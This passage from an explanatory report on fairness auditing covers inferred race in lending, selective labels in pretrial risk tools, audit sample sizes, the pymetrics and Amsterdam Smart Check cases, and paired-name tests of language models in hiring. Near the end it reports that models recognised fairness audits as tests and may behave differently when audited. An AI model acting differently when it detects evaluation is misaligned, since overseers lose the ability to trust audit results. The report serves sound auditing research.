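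*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) explains that under realistic assumptions, neither method's estimate converges to the true gap, even with more applications. It cites a study of small-business loans that found a gap of 1.4 points with fractional counting and 2.3 points when researchers inferred race from photographs.

An auditor can more honestly report the full range of gaps that the data allow, an approach that Xin and colleagues trace to Kallus and colleagues. In the second row of the table, the auditor knows only that the lender approved 73 of 100 people in the richer neighbourhood and 27 of 100 in the poorer one. The true gap could be anything from 94 points in favour of group A to 14 points in favour of group B. Data on surnames and more neighbourhoods would narrow this range, but it could still be too wide for a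 regulator to act on. Lenders may also ask applicants to volunteer their race, for use only in checking compliance, but those who answer may differ from those who don't, as in New York.

According to Xin and colleagues, American regulators used inferred race in a series of cases against car lenders that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Chen and colleagues note that it supported a $98 million fine against one major lender, and that critics objected because the method seemed to overstate disparities.

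In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission joined other federal agencies in no longer enforcing claims of disparate impact, the legal term for adverse impact, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, has also removed or narrowed three protections in its rules against lending discrimination. Two organisations sued over the changes in October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from a group that represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such lawsuit.

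Lenders that don't expect a federal agency to look for these disparities have less reason to measure them. In insurance, however, some states are moving toward testing for them. Xin and colleagues report that a draft testing framework in Colorado and guidance in New York both provide for insurers to infer race when they don't have data on it, so errors in inferring race still matter.

### Criminal justice: outcomes nobody observed

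Suppose an auditor knows every defendant's race and wants to check a tool that predicts whether people will reoffend if a court releases them before trial. A false positive is a defendant who scores high but would not reoffend if released. If judges detain some of the high scorers, the auditor can't find out what those defendants would have done. The auditor also can't simply leave the detained defendants out, because judges base detention partly on the score.

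In a hypothetical example, a risk assessment tool scores 1,000 defendants from each of two groups. In each group, 400 people have high scores, and half of them would reoffend if released. The other 600 have low scores, and 120 of them would reoffend. The tool is equally accurate for both groups, with a false positive rate of 29% (200 of the 680 people who would not reoffend). The judge releases all the low scorers but detains 100 of the high scorers in group A and 300 in group B. If the detained people are typical of high scorers, the auditor sees the following.

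| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released high scorers who did not reoffend | 150 | 50 |
| Released low scorers who did not reoffend | 480 | 480 |
| False positive rate among released people | 24% | 9% |
| Possible range for all defendants | 24% to 34% | 9% to 42% |

In data on released people alone, the tool seems much harsher on group A, although the judge detained three times as many people from group B. Detaining harmless people removes them from the data, which makes the tool look more accurate.

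The range in the last row comes from a short formula. If f released high scorers did not reoffend, n released people in total did not reoffend, and d of the detained people would not have reoffended, then

false positive rate = (f + d) / (n + d).

The auditor knows f and n but not d, which could range from zero to the number of people detained. Group B's rate could therefore be anywhere from 50/530 to 350/830. The two groups' ranges overlap, so the data can't show which group has the higher rate.

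To narrow the range, an auditor has to make assumptions about the people in jail. The simplest is that they resemble released people with the same score. But they may be more dangerous if a judge detained them for something the tool didn't consider, such as a threat against a witness. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, an auditor can learn something from lenient judges, who release people that stricter ones would detain. This doesn't help with defendants whom every judge detains. Tolan adds that unequal release rates affect future tools. If courts release women more often than men, for example, developers have more data on women and can predict their behaviour better.

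An auditor usually knows only whether the police rearrested a released person, which depends partly on how closely the police watch that person's group. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 300 people in each commit an offence. In each group, a tool gives high scores to 200 of the offenders and to 100 of the 700 people who don't offend. The police never arrest an innocent person, but they catch 30% of offenders in group A and 60% in group B, regardless of their scores.

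| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers who offend | 67% | 67% |
| High scorers whom the police arrest | 20% | 40% |
| People who don't offend but have high scores | 14% | 14% |
| People the police don't arrest but who have high scores | 26% | 22% |

An auditor who treats arrests as offences would conclude that high scorers in group B are twice as dangerous as those in group A, and that the tool should raise group B's scores. The false positive rate would also seem lower in group B. Both results would suggest that the tool favours the more heavily policed group, when it treats the groups alike.

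This problem resembles the one with health costs, but it is harder to correct. Obermeyer and colleagues could look up blood tests and diagnoses, but there is no list of the crimes the police missed. Auditors can use outcomes that depend less on patrols, such as whether someone came to court, or restrict the comparison to serious violence, which victims are more likely to report than drug use. Choosing between these requires knowing how the local police and courts work and deciding which harm the audit is about, since a missed court date is a much weaker reason for jailing someone than a likely assault.

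### How many people does an audit need?

Even with perfect records, an auditor needs enough people from each group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ_A² / p + σ_B² / (1 − p)) / (gap − tolerance)².

Here p is the share of the sample that comes from group A, and the tolerance is the largest gap the auditor would accept. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. The variances σ² depend on which error rate the auditor is comparing. If it is the share r of repayers whom a bank refuses, the variance is r(1 − r) / b, where b is the group's base rate.

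In the earlier mortgage example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. Suppose an auditor suspects that the bank refuses 20% of repayers in group A and 25% in group B. The variances are 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 0.267 and 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.4 = 0.469. With equal numbers from each group and no tolerance,

n = 7.85 × (0.267 / 0.5 + 0.469 / 0.5) / 0.05² ≈ 4,620.

The auditor therefore needs about 2,310 people from each group and has to know whether each would repay. The table shows how this number changes with the size of the gap, and what happens if the auditor draws applicants at random and only 5% belong to group B.

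| Repayers refused in groups A and B | Equal numbers from each group | Random sample with 5% from group B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 1,240 | 8,460 |
| 20% and 25% | 4,620 | 30,300 |
| 20% and 22% | 27,300 | 174,000 |

If a regulator tolerates a gap of two points, the auditor has to show that a five-point gap exceeds that limit, which raises the middle figure for equal groups from 4,620 to about 12,800. Rare outcomes also require larger samples. If only 5% of each group has a disease, an auditor needs about 43,600 patients to detect the same five-point gap in the share of sick patients a program misses.

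Auditors need a somewhat smaller sample if they take more people from the group whose error rate is harder to estimate. In the five-point example, the best split is about 43% from group A and 57% from group B, but this reduces the total only to about 4,530. When one group is small, choosing how many people to take from each group, instead of sampling everyone at random, reduces the sample much more. But auditors must then know people's groups in advance, and a car lender doesn't have that information. Singh and colleagues' formula also assumes that the groups and labels are correct, so a large sample would not correct errors caused by inferred race or missed crimes.

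Checking many small groups also creates false alarms, as does checking the many impact ratios in New York's audits. Even if a program treats everybody equally, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Liu and colleagues therefore treat differences between subgroups as tentative until a larger sample confirms them. In very large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Andreswari and colleagues had records of 413,893 emergency visits, so they relied mainly on the size of a difference to judge whether it mattered. What counts as a large difference depends on the field, since one extra missed case in 100 is more serious for heart attacks than for mild eczema.

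### One standard for every field?

With so many choices, an auditor or client can pick the ones that give a flattering result. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that even within health care there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking the programs hospitals use. A common standard would make audits easier to compare and leave less room for selective reporting. Auditors in each field would also not have to discover the same statistical mistakes for themselves.

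Requiring the same fairness measure everywhere would do harm, though. The four-fifths rule makes some sense for job interviews but not for medical tests, as the diabetes example showed. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* warns against applying the usual measures without care, because patient populations and the consequences of errors vary so much. Tolan likewise concludes that fairness constraints must be specific to a field. Liu and colleagues found that testing is the hardest part of an audit to standardise, because each system has different risks.

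Leaving everything to a field's experts is also risky, as the health-cost study illustrates. Predicting cost was normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used programs, including the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A standard written by the industry at the time might well have required programs to use cost as the label, which is what caused the bias.

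Medicine, lending and criminal justice should probably share a standard for how auditors work but have separate rules for what they measure. All three fields face much the same problems with auditors' independence, access to data, sample size calculations and the reporting of people missing from the data. Doctors, lenders and courts know more about which outcomes to measure and which errors are tolerable, but they should have to justify their choices to outsiders, including the people the systems affect. The shared standard could also require auditors to check every model's predictions against at least one outcome other than the one it was trained to predict, such as illness for a program that predicts cost, and let each field choose that outcome.

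## What happened when both approaches were used on the same system?

The hiring company pymetrics and the city of Amsterdam each built a fairness condition into their models, documented their methods and let outsiders examine the results. The models met the condition in tests before launch. But among real applicants, some of pymetrics' models broke the four-fifths rule, and Amsterdam's model became biased against the groups it had previously favoured.

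### Retraining until the model passes

pymetrics assesses job applicants with 12 to 16 short online games based on psychological experiments. The software records how people play, for example how fast they process information and how willing they are to take risks. For each employer, a model then picks out the applicants who play like that employer's best staff.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* how pymetrics trained these models. Between 50 and 100 successful employees played the games, and the model learned to tell them apart from a sample of earlier players. To check fairness, pymetrics used a separate test group, usually of more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each demographic group.

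The software searched for the combination of game features that predicted best with the least difference between groups. Pymetrics recommended people who scored above the 50th percentile and highly recommended those above the 70th, and the final model had to satisfy the four-fifths rule on the test group at both cut-offs. If no model passed, pymetrics' staff could ask the employer to reconsider which employees counted as successful. Pymetrics said it never launched a model that had failed.

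This is a fairness constraint, but pymetrics enforced it by searching for a model that satisfied it rather than by penalizing unfairness or setting a separate threshold for each group. The model did not use an applicant's race or sex as an input, which avoided the main legal objection to group thresholds.

The company also kept records. Before a launch, a data scientist had to answer a checklist of more than 100 questions, copy out the main results by hand and explain in writing any departure from the usual procedure. A second data scientist then reviewed the model and the checklist. pymetrics could have automated much of this, but it wanted its staff to justify their work.

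### What the auditors checked

In the summer of 2020, four researchers from Northeastern University, including Wilson and Mislove, audited pymetrics's process for generating models. Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, and Brookings praised the audit because the researchers were paid before they reported any results. They published a paper with four pymetrics employees and a longer report of their own, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. Their contract let them publish unfavourable findings after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem.

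The auditors read the code behind seven completed projects, one of which came with all its data. They also tried to cheat by acting as an employer that supplies distorted data about its staff. Every route through the code led to the fairness test, so the software either produced a model that passed or produced none. However, the software did not stop a pymetrics employee from uploading an untested model. Preventing this depended on the checklist and the second reviewer, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

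Another possible weakness was missing data. Some groups of players had more gaps in their results than others, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median for all players, which might not suit every group. The auditors filled the gaps in several other ways and retested the model, which still satisfied the four-fifths rule, even at cut-offs as high as the 80th percentile.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had "passed the audit", with several qualifications. They had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to test combinations of race and sex. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, and they could not vouch for models that pymetrics had customised for particular clients.

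The auditors also checked only what happened before launch. They worried that the test group might not resemble real applicants, because it consisted of people who had applied to pymetrics' earlier clients and had chosen to answer questions about race and sex. The company said it retested its models every year on the people who had actually applied, and replaced any that failed. The auditors thought this was a reasonable safeguard but did not audit it.

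### The pooled figures pass, but some positions fail

Six years later, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reported the results for real applicants. pymetrics had given the researchers records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask them to remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto their findings.

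When the researchers pooled all the applications, every group passed. The pymetrics models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio was 0.90. The favourable results Webster cited came from Kassir and colleagues, who worked for pymetrics and had also reported pooled figures.

The American guidelines behind the four-fifths rule apply to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, and they corrected for false alarms from testing hundreds of positions.

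| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 10.6% is 82 out of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, not out of all 1,746. Without the correction for false alarms, the number would be 136, or 17.6%.

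An invented example with two jobs shows how pooling can hide such a problem.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 36 of 100 (36%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 216 of 400 (54%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.90 |

A quarter of the Black applicants in this example want the finance job, where the model disadvantages them much more, but the warehouse job dilutes the disparity until the pooled ratio looks fine. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, an article by the same researchers, describes a more extreme case, in which a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, and the two disparities can cancel out completely. In pymetrics' data, dilution probably mattered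 more than cancelling out, because only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact on white applicants.

Pooling by type of occupation hid nearly as much. A group's overall ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. New York's rules let auditors pool data this way, but Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators measure each position separately. Under pymetrics' written procedure, which Wilson and colleagues quote, staff were already supposed to repeat the test for every position and location.

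The audit had also left out combinations of race and sex. About 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, while 0.6% of applications from women as a whole went to positions with adverse impact on women.

About 60% of the applicants had not stated their race, though pymetrics told its auditors that over 75% of players answer the survey. The difference may arise because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have underestimated the total harm, since they could not count affected people whose race they didn't know or test positions with too few applicants of known race. That is convincing for the number of people and positions affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, as in New York's audits.

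A group measure also can't show whether the same people keep failing, which could happen even if every position had an impact ratio of 1. pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone in several applications. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of the few who applied to ten, 4% got none. Both figures are higher than they would be if the decisions were independent.

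### Why didn't the constraint hold?

Bommasani and colleagues showed that many positions broke the four-fifths rule among real applicants, but not why. They could not see how pymetrics had developed its models or how each model had performed on its test group. Their results don't contradict the audit, because a model can pass on one set of people and fail on another. The explanations that follow are conjecture.

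The most likely explanation is that real applicants differed from the test group. Suppose a model recommends 70% of recent graduates and 30% of everyone else, whatever their race. In the test group, half of the Black people and half of the white people are recent graduates, so the model recommends 50% of each and the impact ratio is 1.0. But at one employer, 80% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants are recent graduates. The same model now recommends 62% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, and the ratio falls to 0.68. Having equal numbers of Black and white people in the test group doesn't prevent this.

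The same model often served several positions. The data contain 555 models for 1,746 positions, and 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company. Even if a model suited the applicants for one job, the applicants for the next might be quite different.

Some of the failing models may have skipped the standard procedure because pymetrics had customised them, and others may date from before the audit. The software may also have chosen some models that passed by luck, because it tried many combinations of features on one test group. With more than 10,000 people in the group, this effect was probably small.

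The annual checks should have caught such failures, but they may have had too little data. An average position received 2,404 applications over the whole period. At the average rates, about 86 of these would have come from people who said they were Black and 342 from people who said they were white. If the model recommended 46% of the first group and 58% of the second, the impact ratio would be 0.79, but the difference would barely be statistically significant. A check on one year's applicants could easily have missed it. No public record shows what the checks found or how many models pymetrics replaced.

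It is also unknown how the models would have done without the constraint. They might have been much worse, in which case the constraint did some good even where it wasn't met.

### When a test becomes a target

Raghavan and Kim anticipated this kind of failure in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. The four-fifths rule began as a rough way for government agencies to decide which employers to examine more closely. An agency applies it to decisions an employer has already made. A developer who trains a model to satisfy the rule has to predict who will apply, and the prediction has to be right about every characteristic the model uses, not just race. A model that passes in New York City may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. There may not be any useful model that passes in both cities.

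Using the rule as a target also gives companies a reason to choose test data that helps their models pass. In the finance job above, the model recommended 36 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants. Suppose these people were the test group and the company added 40 very strong Black players, 36 of whom the model recommended. The rate for Black players would rise to 72 of 140, or 51%, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.86. The model would then pass, but real applicants would be no better off. There is no evidence that pymetrics did this, and it told its auditors that it drew test groups more or less at random from a large pool.

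The rule is also a crude target. If an employer selects 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails. If it selects 90% and 73%, the ratio is 0.81 and it passes, although the gap is 17 percentage points, compared with half a point in the first case. As with New York's median, a company can pass at one cut-off while its ranking still puts one group near the top.

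Raghavan and Kim also worry about losing human judgement. A psychologist who designs a hiring test usually compares several versions, learns why they differ and weighs accuracy against adverse impact. An automatic search chooses by a fixed rule, and the developer may never learn what the alternatives were. pymetrics avoided some of this loss because its data scientists saw the results for the best models, could adjust the selected model and had to write down their reasons.

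They still think such tests are useful, partly because prejudiced labels can't distort a comparison of selection rates. The rule can also push a company to look for an equally accurate model with smaller disparities.

Raghavan and Kim mainly propose measuring different things before and after launch. Before launch, developers have labels, so they can report how accurate a model is for each group and whether a given score means the same thing in every group. After launch, nobody learns how rejected applicants would have performed, but the selection rates come from real people. Raghavan and Kim also argue that passing an audit should not protect a company from later discrimination claims, because such protection would reward companies for manipulating the audit.

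### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful about using an algorithm in its welfare system. The Dutch government had used one to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigating. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among them, and avoid bias.

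During an investigation, officials may demand bank records, summon people to meetings or visit their homes without warning, and payments may be late. Before Smart Check, a caseworker decided whom to refer to the investigators, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong.

The city documented the project thoroughly. It assessed the risks to privacy and human rights, consulted the firm Deloitte and tested the model for bias. Its entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes the data the model used and the human checks that followed its output. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality, age or postcode. The city also chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and gave journalists several versions of the model.

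Its records also described weaknesses in the labels. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up the prejudices of the officials who carried them out. The city admitted that judging whether an application deserved investigation was partly subjective.

A council of 15 people, including welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some features, such as age. The council still considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project altogether, but the city went ahead.

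### Choosing a measure and correcting the model

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on four measures of fairness. Being flagged means the model recommends an investigation.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
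| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. Such measures generally conflict when base rates differ between groups, so the city had to choose. It chose the second, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

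That choice has a drawback. If p is the share of a group whose applications need investigating, then

wrongly flagged share = false positive rate × (1 − p).

The figures in the table imply that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would meet the city's condition exactly, but it would still flag 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 28% of the Dutch applicants who needed none.

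In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely than Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

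The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite biases and wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

The data scientists corrected the model by reweighing the past cases used to train it. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

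Other gaps remained or grew. The city had not tried to correct the bias against men. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that reweighing increased the difference. The city had not compared parents with other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model corrected for nationality could still be unfair to groups such as migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to find.

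### The bias reverses in the pilot

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

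The model flagged too many applicants because more than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally referred only about 7% of applicants. A model trained on such data would greatly overestimate how often ordinary applications had problems. The city could have dealt with this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The applicants may have changed, or the officials checking the flags may have judged cases differently from the experts in the earlier test. Chance may also explain part of the reversal. In an invented example, a pilot covers 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flags 80 of the men and 98 of the women, so women are about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time.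 With a higher rate of wrong flags, the same 22% difference would be less likely to occur by chance.

The team wanted another 12 months or so to improve the model. But in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimates the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

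### What did each approach contribute?

In both cases the constraint worked on the data its makers had and committed them to a standard that others could check. Bommasani and colleagues judged pymetrics by the rule the company had chosen, and Amsterdam's officials could tell that their pilot had failed because they had already decided what would count as fair. But the constraints did not protect groups they left out, such as Black women and parents, and could not adapt when the applicants changed.

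The pymetrics audit was honest and technically careful, and it gave employers good evidence that the company followed its own procedure. But an employer that read only the word "passed" could easily have taken it as evidence about its own applicants. A better audit would have required the company's code, its annual checks broken down by position, and the number of applicants whose race was unknown.

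Amsterdam's documentation was more useful because it covered decisions, earlier versions and results from real cases. Lighthouse Reports could trace how the bias changed between versions, although the city would not release individual records and could not fully reproduce some of its own figures. The public record was less reliable. The city last edited its entry in the Algorithm Register in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the pilot. The entry lists the system as out of use but still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than current practice does and is better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

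Checking real decisions after launch did more than anything else to expose the problems, and it helped most where someone had the authority to act. Amsterdam found the bias and stopped within months. The public learned about pymetrics' failing positions because the company voluntarily shared its data with independent researchers, but this came more than three years after the last applications. Bommasani and colleagues fear that results like theirs will discourage other companies from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

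Amsterdam's decisions still weren't fair after it stopped Smart Check. The city went back to its caseworkers, and its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

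## Do the two approaches work on language models?

pymetrics trained its models for particular employers and knew which features each one used. A manager can now skip all of that by pasting a résumé into a general language model such as ChatGPT, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to carry out written instructions, and asking whether the applicant deserves an interview.

A conventional hiring model uses a fixed list of features, which a company can document, survey people about or shorten. A language model takes in the whole résumé, so anything in it can act as a feature, including the applicant's college, hobbies and writing style. Deleting the name doesn't make the rest anonymous. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test of nine models in which the wording of résumés still revealed who the applicants were after identifying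 details were removed.

The makers of a general language model also don't train it to predict a single outcome, such as which employees do well, so there is no recorded outcome for measuring equalised odds or predictive parity. Outsiders know little about the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, describes the data as a mixture of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. That description is not detailed enough to fill in a datasheet. Because users set their own tasks, the maker also can't choose target selection rates for uses it doesn't know about.

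### Changing only the name

Auditors can still compare a model's answers in a paired test, where they submit the same résumé twice and change only a signal of the applicant's group, usually the name. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and the résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The method suits language models because it needs no label. The two applicants have identical qualifications, so an auditor doesn't have to know how well either would do the job.

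Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented applicants and had to answer "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. Only pairs with different answers affect the result:

gap = (pairs where only the white-named applicant got a yes − pairs where only the Black-named applicant did) / all pairs.

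For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, the gap was 2.1 percentage points in favour of white-sounding names, calculated as (953 − 443) / 24,024. A large experiment on American employers found a gap of 1.6 points. The newer models produced different results.

| Model | Released | Gap in favour of white-sounding names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
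| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 points (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (could be chance) |

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, though two of those results may be false alarms from testing so many models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while most of the newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations, but the older generation consists of one model.

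A test of salary estimates found the opposite bias. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher estimates on average in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. With GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

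Part of that gap came from the descriptions rather than the names, because the researchers had deliberately given the male versions words such as "technical lead" and the female ones words such as "people manager". When they used identical descriptions on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing the expert. Most of the models, including GPT-3.5, were also fairly old.

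In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found no clear bias in either direction. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Black-sounding names got hiring ratings 0.05 points higher than white-sounding ones, and the shortlisting rates for the two groups differed by 0.2 percentage points.

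To check that their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted some in the data. When they moved one group down the rankings by 0.5 places, they measured a shift of 0.48, but they couldn't reliably detect a shift of 0.1. They later added more hiring data and ruled out a ranking penalty against Black-sounding names of more than about 0.05 places. They could not rule out a penalty that small in lending or emergency care. The study also used only 12 basic profiles in each field.

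### Why the audits disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different models, and some from asking different questions. A model may recommend women for interviews more often than men and still predict lower pay for them. The choice of signal also matters, since *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different signals of the same race or sex changed models' answers in different ways. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied the profiles for Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, warns that Hispanic-sounding names may also suggest that someone is an immigrant.

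A paired test is also easy to recognise. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study always ranked four applications as equal when only the names differed. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the equal rankings don't necessarily show that the models are fair. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models answered 89% of the time that it was a test of fairness or bias. A company that wants to cheat has to recognise an audit first, but a language model may behave differently in an audit without anybody at the company intending it.

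Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on disguised tests. They varied the applicants' qualifications and rotated the names, so that over many rankings each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of belonging to any group. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could mistake the effect of position for racial bias.

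A name can change many individual decisions even when the average results are equal. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 (15%) of Gao and colleagues' pairs. It chose the Black-named applicant in roughly 2,180 of these and the white-named one in 1,460, so most of the differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of three points. If the two numbers had been equal, the model would have passed a test of average results, even though the name would still have decided who got an interview in 15% of pairs.

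Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found something similar when models summarised résumés for someone else to judge. In nearly a million summaries, the facts stayed much the same whatever the name, but the praise and criticism varied, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group, an effect that an ordinary fairness audit might miss. Auditors should therefore publish the share of decisions that changed as well as the gap between groups.

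### A model that can't judge will look fair

A program that approves everybody passes every paired test. Webster checked for this problem by submitting three résumés without names to eight AI platforms. Each platform scored each résumé for the job it suited best and for two other jobs. These are the average scores out of 100 for a human resources manager job, from the fast versions of two platforms.

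| Applicant's experience | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 83 | 92 |
| Managing a call-centre team | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

In the bias test, Grok gave the human resources résumé the same average score whatever the name, which made it seem fair. But it hardly distinguished suitable applicants from unsuitable ones.

Webster then wrote two résumés for an invented service worker with no financial experience who was applying to be a finance director. The second was full of financial terms used in silly ways, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave the first résumé 15 points and the second 92. The slow version of Mistral's LeChat gave them 10 and 89.5. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both low scores.

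These were free products from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But employers can repeat the test cheaply, and a bias audit is hard to interpret without it. Testing competence brings back the problem of the label, because somebody has to decide which applicants are good. Webster asked three experienced recruiters to score the résumés for their intended jobs. Their scores differed, but all three put the résumés in the same order. An auditor can therefore start with applicants whose order is obvious, and repeat the runs to see whether the scores are stable. When the slow version of Gemini scored a single résumé repeatedly, its scores typically varied by almost 30% of their average.

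### Telling the model not to discriminate

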